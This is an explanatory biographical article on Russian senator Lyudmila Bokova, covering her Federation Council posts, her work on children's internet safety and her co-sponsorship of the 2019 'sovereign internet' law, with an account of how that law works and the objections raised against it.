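# Lyudmila Bokova: a political career from Saratov to the Federation Council

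## How did Lyudmila Bokova become a senator for Saratov Oblast?

Lyudmila Bokova is a Russian politician who represented Saratov Oblast, a region on the Volga, in the Federation Council until April 2020. The Federation Council is the upper house of Russia's parliament, and its members are usually called senators. Outside Russia she is known mostly for the "sovereign internet" law of 2019, which was meant to let the Russian part of the internet run independently of the global network. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that she drafted the bill with fellow senator Andrei Klishas and Andrei Lugovoi, a deputy in the State Duma, the lower house.

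The constitution gives each Russian region two seats in the Federation Council, one for a representative of the regional executive and one for a representative of the regional legislature. It leaves the method of choosing them to ordinary law, which parliament has rewritten several times. Voters directly elected only the first senators, in 1993. From 1996, the governor and the speaker of the regional assembly held the two seats by virtue of their offices. A law of 2000 replaced them with a senator named by the governor, whom the assembly could block only by a two-thirds vote, and another elected by the assembly. From 2011, new senators also had to hold elected office already, generally in the regional assembly or on a municipal council in the same region.

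The next rewrite came into force in January 2013 and was the law when Bokova began her last term. It treats the two seats quite differently:

- A candidate for governor submits three names along with the election papers, and the winner appoints one of the three to the Federation Council.
- The assembly elects its senator from among its own deputies, and the deputy it chooses gives up the regional seat.

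A senator's term is tied to that of the governor or regional assembly that chose them, so the seat is up for appointment again after a regional election.

Bokova appears to have held both of Saratov's seats, one after the other. The evidence is clearer for the second. On 21 September 2017 she replaced Oleg Alekseyev, a United Russia politician who had been a senator for just under a year, and on 8 April 2020 he replaced her. The Saratov Oblast Duma, the regional legislature, elected Alekseyev in 2020 while he was one of its deputies, so this was the legislature's seat.

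She had been a senator for years by then. On 12 March 2014 she briefed reporters on upcoming parliamentary hearings, and TASS's *Upper house to discuss internet security policy for children* described her as a senator and head of the chamber's body on the information society. But the legislature's seat was taken in 2014. Mikhail Isayev held it after Valentin Zavadnikov, who left in November 2011, and before Alekseyev. If Bokova already sat for Saratov in March 2014, she must have been the governor's representative.

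The date of that first appointment is unconfirmed, and so is the governor who made it. It was more likely Valery Radaev, who took office in April 2012, but it could have been his predecessor, Pavel Ipatov. The older rules probably applied either way. Radaev first became governor after the president nominated him and the regional assembly approved him. He did not face voters until 2017, so he had no earlier election at which to submit three names. Under the older rules, Bokova would normally have needed an elected seat in the region before becoming a senator. Whether she held one, and which, is also unconfirmed.

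The electoral calendar helps explain the switch in September 2017. Saratov Oblast elected a governor and a new regional Duma on the same day that month, which reopened both Federation Council seats. Bokova had to be a deputy of the new Duma to take the legislature's seat, so she must have won a place in it and given it up within days. Alekseyev also won a place in the Duma but stayed in the region, which left him eligible to return to the Federation Council when her seat fell vacant.

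Her life before parliament is much harder to document. Some accounts say she studied law, and there is also a suggestion that she trained and worked as a schoolteacher in Balashov, a town in the west of the oblast. Both claims are unconfirmed, though both could be true. A senator does not need a law degree, even to draft laws, so neither her seat nor her later work on internet legislation shows whether she has one.

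Bokova left the Federation Council almost two and a half years before her term was due to end, since the Duma that had elected her was due to sit until September 2022. A job in the federal government would explain the timing, because a senator cannot also hold an executive post. She has been linked to the post of deputy minister of digital development, which would fit her work on the internet, but that appointment and what she has done since are unconfirmed.

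## Which posts did she hold in the Federation Council?

Bokova held two known posts in the Federation Council. In 2014 she chaired its temporary commission on the development of the information society. Later she was a deputy chair of its Committee on Constitutional Legislation and State Building.

Committees do much of the chamber's routine work. Once the State Duma passes a bill, the Federation Council can approve or reject it but cannot rewrite it. A committee reads the bill first and recommends how to vote. It has to work fast, because most bills count as approved if the chamber does not take them up within 14 days. The chamber must consider bills on taxes, treaties and a few other subjects. The constitutional committee recommended the sovereign internet law on a Friday for a debate the following Monday, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Adoption of law on stable Runet recommended*. A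 senator must introduce her own bills in the State Duma, whatever post she holds.

The Federation Council sets up a temporary commission for one subject or task and can close it afterwards, whereas its committees are permanent. In June 2013, for example, the chamber's speaker, Valentina Matviyenko, announced a commission to find out whether foreign security services were watching Russians on social networks. She wanted it to include outside specialists as well as senators, according to Interfax's *Federation Council commission to probe U.S. surveillance of Russians' private life* (2013). Such a commission can question officials and publish recommendations, but they are not binding.

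### The commission and the committee

Bokova was running the information society commission by 12 March 2014 and still was on 6 October. English versions of its name vary. TASS called it a committee, while the Presidential Library's *Internet and society* (2014) called it a commission. *The State Will Support Domestic Software Developers* (2014), from the Russian security trade magazine RUБЕЖ, gives the fullest title, "Interim Commission of the Federation Council on the development of the information society". The word "Interim" rules out a permanent committee.

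The commission's start and end dates are unconfirmed, as is the exact date Bokova took over. Her predecessor was probably Ruslan Gattarov, a former senator for Chelyabinsk Oblast, but that is also unconfirmed. By October 2014 he was an adviser to Matviyenko, yet RUБЕЖ quoted him at length on the commission's plans. His having once run the commission would explain this, though an adviser on information might have known the plans anyway.

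The chamber also had a commission on information policy, which is easy to confuse with Bokova's. The Presidential Library's *Internet and Law* identifies Lyudmila Narusova as its chair and reports her comments on changes to Russia's information law. The governor of Bryansk recalled Narusova from the chamber on 22 October 2012 (Earle, 2012, *Sobchak's Mother Gone From Federation Council*). By July 2019 Alexei Pushkov headed an Interim Commission on Information Policy and Cooperation with the Media. TASS's *Russian senate working on measures to resist Western information warfare* describes its work as countering foreign pressure on Russian media, a very different subject from school lessons and software purchasing. There is no sign that Bokova held a post in either body.

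Her job on the constitutional committee is harder to date. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog called her the committee's deputy chairwoman in an undated article, *Russian Senator States Propagation of Cryptocurrency is Inevitable*. In it, she cites a well-known European Court of Justice ruling on bitcoin. If she meant the October 2015 ruling, which exempted exchanges between bitcoin and ordinary money from value-added tax, she was a deputy chair at some point after that month. She could have joined the committee well before then. Some accounts call her first deputy chair, a rank above the other deputies, but that title and the date of any promotion are unconfirmed.

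The committee handles constitutional amendments, elections, the courts, citizens' rights and the organization of state bodies. It also examines the president's candidates for the highest courts before the chamber votes on them. Andrei Klishas, her co-author on the sovereign internet bill, chaired it. Little of the committee's work concerns technology, so she seems to have brought her interest in digital policy with her.

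### The March 2014 hearings on children's safety online

Her best-documented work at the commission is a set of parliamentary hearings on 14 March 2014. Matviyenko, who also headed a presidential council on children's rights, was to chair them and give the main report. Two days earlier, Bokova told reporters the problem was that children did not know enough about behaving safely online, mainly because schools had no proper courses on it. She said teachers also lacked digital skills. Neither TASS nor the Presidential Library reported any survey or test supporting this, so it is best read as her judgment.

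The senators planned to discuss these remedies:

- Schools would teach compulsory courses on information security, and the model programs for general education would change to make room for them.
- Teachers would have to meet set standards for working safely online. Responsibility would also spread beyond the teachers of computing and "life safety", a Russian school subject about emergencies, to those who teach other subjects.
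- One region would test a "Children's Internet", a limited number of safe and educational sites with addresses ending in .дети, the Russian for "children". If the test went well, the project could extend to the whole country.

These proposals come from previews of the hearings. The senators' formal recommendations at the hearings are unconfirmed, but what happened to each proposal afterwards can be traced.

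The courses came closest to happening, although schools had to hold only one lesson, much less than a compulsory course. All Russian schools were due to teach the lesson, on web security, at some point between Monday and Thursday in the last week of October 2014, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Schoolchildren to Get Crash Course on Web Security* (2014). The Education and Science Ministry's outline covered spam, malware, cyberbullying, privacy and copyright.

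In *Internet safety lesson to continue in November*, the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ, which runs Russia's national domains, credits Bokova with conceiving the national internet safety lesson. The notice gives no year, but it names Andrei Vorobyev as the center's director. His predecessor, Andrei Kolesnikov, still had the job when the center published its review of 2014, so the lesson must have continued into 2015 or later. By then it had grown into a season of events, with school visits, an online tournament and a television program, filmed at the Federation Council, in which Bokova took part. The center worked on the project with her, but its account fits what she was asking for in March 2014.

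In a more contentious part of the 2014 lesson, pupils were to pick out "malicious information" from a set of examples, but the ministry did not disclose the examples or explain the phrase in its statement. The Moscow Times reported this alongside claims by officials and state media that Western news reports were harmful to Russia. In March, the month of the hearings, the media regulator had blocked the opposition news site Grani.ru and opposition politician Alexei Navalny's blog. In October it gave the newspaper Novaya Gazeta a warning for extremism.

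Nobody has defined this category of bad information, so it could easily come to include news the government dislikes as well as spam, which few people would object to teaching children about. A teacher would have little guidance on where to draw the line. The examples used in the lesson are undisclosed, so it is unclear whether it worked that way in practice.

The plan to raise teachers' skills has fewer known results. No national standard is known to have come out of the hearings, though teachers in at least some regions got voluntary help. A staff member of the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ gave a webinar on common threats and the hotlines for reporting them to lecturers at a teacher-training institute in Leningrad Oblast, and planned another for teachers and librarians in Belgorod. In February 2024 the center was still sending its own staff into a Moscow school to teach fourth-graders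 about phishing and fakes, according to its *Safe Internet Lesson in Lefortovo*.

The government was also still working on the problem in May 2023, when it approved a revised child-protection strategy that again included plans to improve pupils' digital literacy, according to the BEARR Trust's *Russian Government approves strategy to protect children from harmful information* (2023). The measures of 2014 probably did not do enough, and the dangers probably changed faster than the lessons.

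#### What happened to the "Children's Internet"

A foundation called Smart Internet applied for the .дети domain in April 2012 to ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's address system. The communications ministry, the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ and others supported the application. According to the Technical Center of Internet, the domain entered the root servers, the machines at the top of that system, on the night of 26 February 2014, more than two weeks before the hearings. The domain was not the senators' idea, but they added the plan to build a children's network on it and try it out in one region first.

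No such pilot is known to have taken place, and the domain's launch soon made the idea obsolete. Trademark holders could register names from 7 April, and two further restricted phases ran from June to September, according to ICANN's *Sunrise Details*.

ICANN also gives 16 September as the start of the trademark claims period, which normally starts at the same time as general registration. The domain therefore seems to have gone from nothing to a national launch in about six months, without a regional test.

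The .дети domain has lasted, but it is small. By its sixth anniversary, in 2020, it had hundreds of sites, according to the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ. By comparison, .ru had about 4.86 million names at the end of 2014, according to the center's *Russian Domain Space 2014* (2015). In 2024 a catalog of the best .дети sites for children, parents and teachers had 150 entries. Twelve years after the launch, specialists were still checking the domain's sites around the clock for unwanted content, the center reported.

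That checking can make the sites themselves safer, but a child with an ordinary browser can leave .дети by typing another address. To turn the domain into a closed children's network, parents, schools or internet providers would have to block everything else, including most of the useful internet. The previews of the hearings describe which sites the network would contain but not how it would keep children there. Without blocking, the project depends on children choosing it. According to the Presidential Library's *Internet and society* notice on the new domain, Vladimir Mamontov, the foundation's director, hoped they would find it more interesting than dangerous content, which was a lot to expect from a few hundred sites.

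### Russian software and cryptocurrency

By October 2014 the commission was discussing state purchases of software. At a meeting in Sochi during an electronics conference, Bokova called for Russian products to have priority. She said officials and the industry had agreed on the main issues and had a road map for the regulations, RUБЕЖ reported. Gattarov added that a register of Russian software was in preparation. Developers would have to meet requirements to join it, but these were not yet finished.

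Most of this did happen. A law of June 2015 created the register, and from January 2016 state bodies had to justify buying a foreign program if the register listed a Russian equivalent. It is hard to tell how much of this came from Bokova's commission, because the communications, industry and economic development ministries were working on the same plan.

Such a rule mostly hurts buyers, who have fewer products to choose from and may end up with a worse or more expensive one. Russian developers, meanwhile, face less pressure to improve. Bokova acknowledged some of this tension when she said the policy should respect the interests of customers as well as developers. The argument for the rule is that foreign suppliers can leave. Microsoft, Oracle and SAP suspended sales in Russia in 2022, and offices that had already switched to Russian software had less to replace.

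Bokova took a milder line on cryptocurrency than some other officials. Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles serious crimes, wanted criminal penalties for bitcoin operations. Bokova, by then a deputy chair of the constitutional committee, answered that cryptocurrency would inevitably spread in Russia and that the state should regulate how people issue and trade it. ForkLog quoted her as saying, "Controlling shall not always start with criminal penalty."

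She shared part of Bastrykin's concern and wanted the rules to guard against the financing of terrorism and other crimes. She suggested ending the anonymity of transactions, perhaps by having the parties tell the authorities who they were. The people the state most wants to identify are the least likely to do this, and identification is easier at an exchange, which can ask its customers for it, than between two people who send bitcoin directly to each other.

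Russia chose a compromise between the two positions. A law passed in July 2020, a few months after Bokova left the chamber, let Russians own cryptocurrency but barred them from accepting it as payment for goods and services.

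## What was her part in the 2019 "sovereign internet" law?

Bokova, Klishas and Lugovoi introduced the sovereign internet law in the State Duma on 14 December 2018 as bill 608767-7, but the idea was probably not hers. By then the communications ministry had spent years on similar drafts, and Russia's Security Council, which advises the president on defense and security, was tired of waiting.

The sponsors presented the bill as an answer to the White House's *National Cyber Strategy of the United States of America* (2018). In their explanatory note, they complained that Washington had "directly and baselessly" accused Moscow of hacking and argued that Russia had to protect its part of the internet, according to Meduza's *Here's how Russia would actually build its own, autonomous Internet*. Lugovoi warned that the United States might restrict access to the servers the Russian internet depends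 on, according to The Bell's *Hawks propose a Chinese-style plan to isolate Russian internet*.

The American strategy names Russia as an adversary, along with China, Iran and North Korea. But experts at the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, saw no threat in it to disconnect Russia from the internet, according to *Az orosz „szuverén internet” törvényről* (Tölgyesi, 2020), a Hungarian study of the law. James Lewis, an American think-tank researcher who did not speak for the government, had suggested blocking Russian websites for one day in response to election interference. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, guessed that this suggestion had frightened the law's sponsors.

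Bokova's known remarks on the bill all concern its funding. In December she said the national program "Digital Economy" and Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, would pay for it. She gave much the same answer in February, admitted she did not know the total cost, and suggested the question could wait for the second reading, according to Meduza's *The Russian government is planning to isolate the country's Internet* (2019). Klishas and Lugovoi did most of the public arguing for the law.

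### How the law works

The internet consists of many separate networks that pass data to one another. Routing means choosing the path that data takes between them, which network operators normally do based on speed and price. The domain name system translates a site's readable address, or domain name, such as example.com, into the numerical address that computers use.

The law gives the state a hold on both, as Richter (2019), in *Sovereign Internet Law adopted*, explains in a summary for the Council of Europe's media-law service:

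- **Exchange points:** Networks often meet at shared exchange points to swap traffic. Roskomnadzor keeps a register of approved points, and operators may not use any others. It also registers the lines that cross the border.
- **Equipment:** Operators must install devices that the state supplies free of charge. These use deep packet inspection, which means examining the data itself as well as the address on it, and they can block or redirect traffic.
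- **Central control:** If there is a threat to the "stability, security and integrity" of the Russian internet, Roskomnadzor can take over routing through a new monitoring center. The government decides what counts as a threat.
- **Domain names:** Russia sets up its own domain name system, which providers had to start using in 2021.

Operators must also take part in regular drills. To see how the parts fit together, suppose that someone in Saratov opens a foreign news site:

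1. The browser needs the site's numerical address, so it sends the name to the domain name system. The national system can return the right address, a false one or none at all. A false address could take the reader to a server that the government controls, according to Reporters Without Borders' *Russia* (2019).
2. With the right address, the browser sends its request as packets, which are small blocks of data. They pass through the state's device in the provider's network. If Roskomnadzor has banned the site, the device can discard them, and the page does not load.
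3. Otherwise the packets travel on, through a registered exchange point or a direct link to another network, and cross the border on a registered line. The page comes back by a similar path.
4. In an emergency, Roskomnadzor can change the path or close it. The foreign page may then fail to load even though nobody has banned it, while sites hosted in Russia can keep working.

Russia already had a list of banned sites, but each provider did its own blocking. This worked badly against Telegram, a messaging service that refused to give the Federal Security Service (FSB) its encryption keys. In April 2018 Roskomnadzor tried to stop it by blocking whole ranges of IP addresses, about 18 million at the peak. This disrupted many unrelated services, while Telegram mostly kept working. Equipment that can recognize an app's traffic does not have to rely on its address, so the new devices seemed likely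 to block much more precisely.

### How the bill passed

The State Duma approved the bill at first reading on 12 February 2019, by 334 votes to 47. The ruling party, United Russia, supported it, but the three main opposition parties, including Lugovoi's own Liberal Democratic Party, did not. Before the second reading, deputies changed how the bill divided powers between state bodies and added a provision for establishing the types of threats, Interfax-Ukraine reported. The basic design stayed much the same.

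The bill passed its third reading on 16 April by 307 votes to 68. Three days later the constitutional committee recommended it to the Federation Council. According to TASS's *Stable Runet law follows global information security trend, says expert*, Bokova was by then first deputy to the committee's chair, Klishas. Two of the bill's three sponsors therefore led the committee that examined it.

The Federation Council approved the bill on 22 April, and President Vladimir Putin signed it on 1 May. Most of the law came into force on 1 November 2019, and the provisions on encryption and the national domain name system followed on 1 January 2021. The law passed in less than five months, but officials still had to write about 30 sets of detailed rules, and in December 2019 they were still testing the equipment on internet users in the Urals.

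### Who wrote it?

Press accounts disagree about Bokova's role. TASS and The Moscow Times credited all three sponsors with devising the bill. The Bell described a group headed by Klishas and named only Lugovoi as its other key figure. Global Voices, an international network of bloggers and journalists, named only those two as authors. Bokova's omission is weak evidence that she did little, because reporters had obvious reasons to pick out both men. Klishas had just proposed fines for insulting the authorities online, and Britain accuses Lugovoi of poisoning the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko, which he denies.

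In July 2014 the Security Council, the communications ministry and the FSB held the first drills to test how the Russian internet would cope with a disconnection. The communications ministry published an earlier draft of the law in November 2016. Later versions added state control of routing and a 20% cap on foreign ownership of exchange points, but the finance and economic development ministries objected, and the draft never reached the Duma. In November 2017 the Security Council told the communications ministry to try again by April 2018, but the ministry missed the deadline.

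The deputy minister in charge was Alexey Sokolov, a former FSB officer who had advised Nikolai Patrushev, the council's secretary. *A sovereign guardian* (Kolomychenko, 2019) cites a former ministry employee who said the council gave up on Sokolov's negotiations, instead "hurling their wishlist into the State Duma through senators." Former ministry employees also told the Internet Governance Project that the council was the main party interested in the bill. These sources are anonymous, and some may be the same people. But their account fits the dates, and it explains why two senators and a deputy with no direct connection to internet infrastructure introduced such a technical bill. A senator can submit a bill directly to the Duma without the agreement of the ministries involved, which a government bill needs.

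The budget also suggests that officials wrote the bill. The government had approved the monitoring center in December 2017, and the Duma set aside 1.8 billion rubles for it in November 2018, a month before the bill appeared. An opposition deputy joked that the government must be Nostradamus, since it had saved money for a bill that "three cranks" had yet to introduce. The funding shows that one of the bill's main institutions was already government policy, but it does not prove that officials wrote the text, because the center's original job was narrower than the one the bill gave it.

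In *Who Is Responsible for the Demise of the Russian Internet*, Kolomychenko (2026) traces the ideas behind the law to the presidential administration. This is compatible with her earlier account, because the Security Council's staff is part of that administration.

Bokova's role was most likely to sponsor the bill and use her right to introduce it, though she may also have helped write it. The sponsors' version differed a good deal from the ministry's drafts, and it is unclear who made the changes. She had worked on internet policy since at least 2014, so she could have helped make them, but no known document or witness links her to a particular provision.

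### The objections and the sponsors' replies

The sponsors had promised that the law would require no federal budget spending. The government disagreed in its official comments, and experts advising it estimated that the law would cost 25 billion rubles initially, plus as much as 134 billion a year to compensate operators. Klishas replied that the state's information security program already contained more than 20 billion. Meduza found that this money was meant for other things, not the traffic-control devices.

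The government later allocated 30.8 billion rubles through "Digital Economy," including 20.8 billion for the equipment. Bokova had named the right source, but the sponsors' original promise was wrong because the money was federal.

Lugovoi gave a different answer on cost, saying that operators already installed protective equipment and would only have to tell the monitoring center about it. That is hard to reconcile with the bill, under which Roskomnadzor was to supply the devices.

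Critics also asked what threats the law would protect Russia from. The text does not define a threat, and Oleg Nilov, a deputy from the party A Just Russia, objected that the sponsors meant to work out the list of threats during drills, after parliament had voted. It makes some sense to leave part of this to the government, which can update a list faster than parliament can amend a law. But the list also determines when Roskomnadzor may take control of the network, and the law does not limit how many threats the government can include.

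Lugovoi's account of the danger was confused. He said that every Russian site was registered on a root server in the United States or Europe, and that without access to this server people would need a nine-digit password to open the site. Root servers direct computers to the operators of domains such as .ru and do not list individual sites, and Russia already had copies of them. The country's main business lobby, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, made this point when it argued that Washington could not switch off the Russian internet by command.

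His better argument came from precedents. During the first-reading debate he shouted "This isn't kindergarten!" and claimed that the United States had once turned off all the websites in Syria, according to Asia-Plus, a Tajik news agency. Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, said that US hackers had accidentally knocked out a router at a major Syrian provider in 2012 while trying to spy on its traffic. Supporters of the bill also pointed to Crimea, where international payment systems stopped working under the 2014 sanctions. Both cases show that outsiders can cut off important services, but neither involved the domain name system, and a national copy of it would not have helped.

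The sponsors also wanted to keep traffic between Russian users from passing through foreign networks. An industry association had measured the traffic that did so at 1.61% of the total, which is very little to justify the cost of controlling the rest.

Much of the industry doubted the equipment would work. At the one known meeting between the Duma's information policy committee and the industry, in January 2019, 13 of 33 speakers opposed the bill or had serious objections. They included three of the largest mobile operators and the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ, which also worked with Bokova on internet safety lessons. Yandex and Mail.ru, two of Russia's biggest internet companies, supported the idea but wanted more work on the details. Mikhail Klimarev, director of the Internet Protection Society, warned that a single control center would become the main target in a cyberwar.

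The problem soon affected Yandex. In March 2019 attackers exploited a flaw in the existing blocking system: the owner of a banned domain can point it at someone else's numerical address. Some small operators blocked Yandex addresses as a result. Larger ones sent all Yandex traffic through their own inspection equipment, which slowed it down for several days. The new law would put similar equipment in every operator's network.

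The most serious objection to the law is that it enables censorship. On 24 April, two days after the Federation Council's vote, Reporters Without Borders and nine other groups asked Putin not to sign the bill. They argued that Roskomnadzor could block sites without a court order and without the public knowing what it had blocked or why, and that this broke Russia's treaty obligations on free expression. Lugovoi had already answered such fears in Interfax's *Law on autonomous Runet doesn't envisage disconnection of users from Web*, saying, "We are not going to disconnect anyone." TASS reported that the chamber's speaker, Matviyenko, also called isolating Russia "pointless and impossible."

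These replies deal only with a complete cut-off, not with selective blocking, which is easier and much more tempting for a government. Alexander Zharov, then the head of Roskomnadzor, was more open about blocking. On 9 April 2019, a week before the Duma's final vote, he said the law would help fight banned resources, including Telegram.

Alexei Kurinny, a Communist deputy, had pointed out during the debate that if the worry was disconnection, officials could duplicate the domain name infrastructure without changing the law. The sponsors never gave a convincing answer. A backup would have dealt with most of the danger they described, and the inspection devices are mainly useful for controlling what people in Russia can access online.

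### How Russia uses these powers now

In November 2025 the government published new rules for central control of the internet. Since 1 March 2026 they have let Roskomnadzor isolate or reroute traffic during large outages, cyberattacks, failures of critical infrastructure or a loss of access to other networks, according to The Moscow Times' *After Expanding Online Control, Lawmaker Insists Russia Will Stay Connected* (2025). Sergei Boyarsky, head of the Duma's information policy committee, said the decree "merely updates" the 2019 rules and that nobody planned to cut Russia off from foreign services.

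By April 2026, however, the state had completely blocked Telegram and WhatsApp, introduced "white lists" of approved sites and repeatedly shut down mobile internet, Kolomychenko reported. The critics who had expected the controls to fail for technical reasons were too optimistic. Not all of these restrictions depend on the 2019 law, though. When Moscow lost mobile internet for almost three weeks in March, for example, FSB officers gave operators the order directly. The ministry also told companies to shut out users of VPNs, which disguise a user's location and get around blocks, by 15 April or lose their place on the white lists, according to Meduza's *FSB unit linked to Navalny poisoning now controls Russia's internet* (2026).
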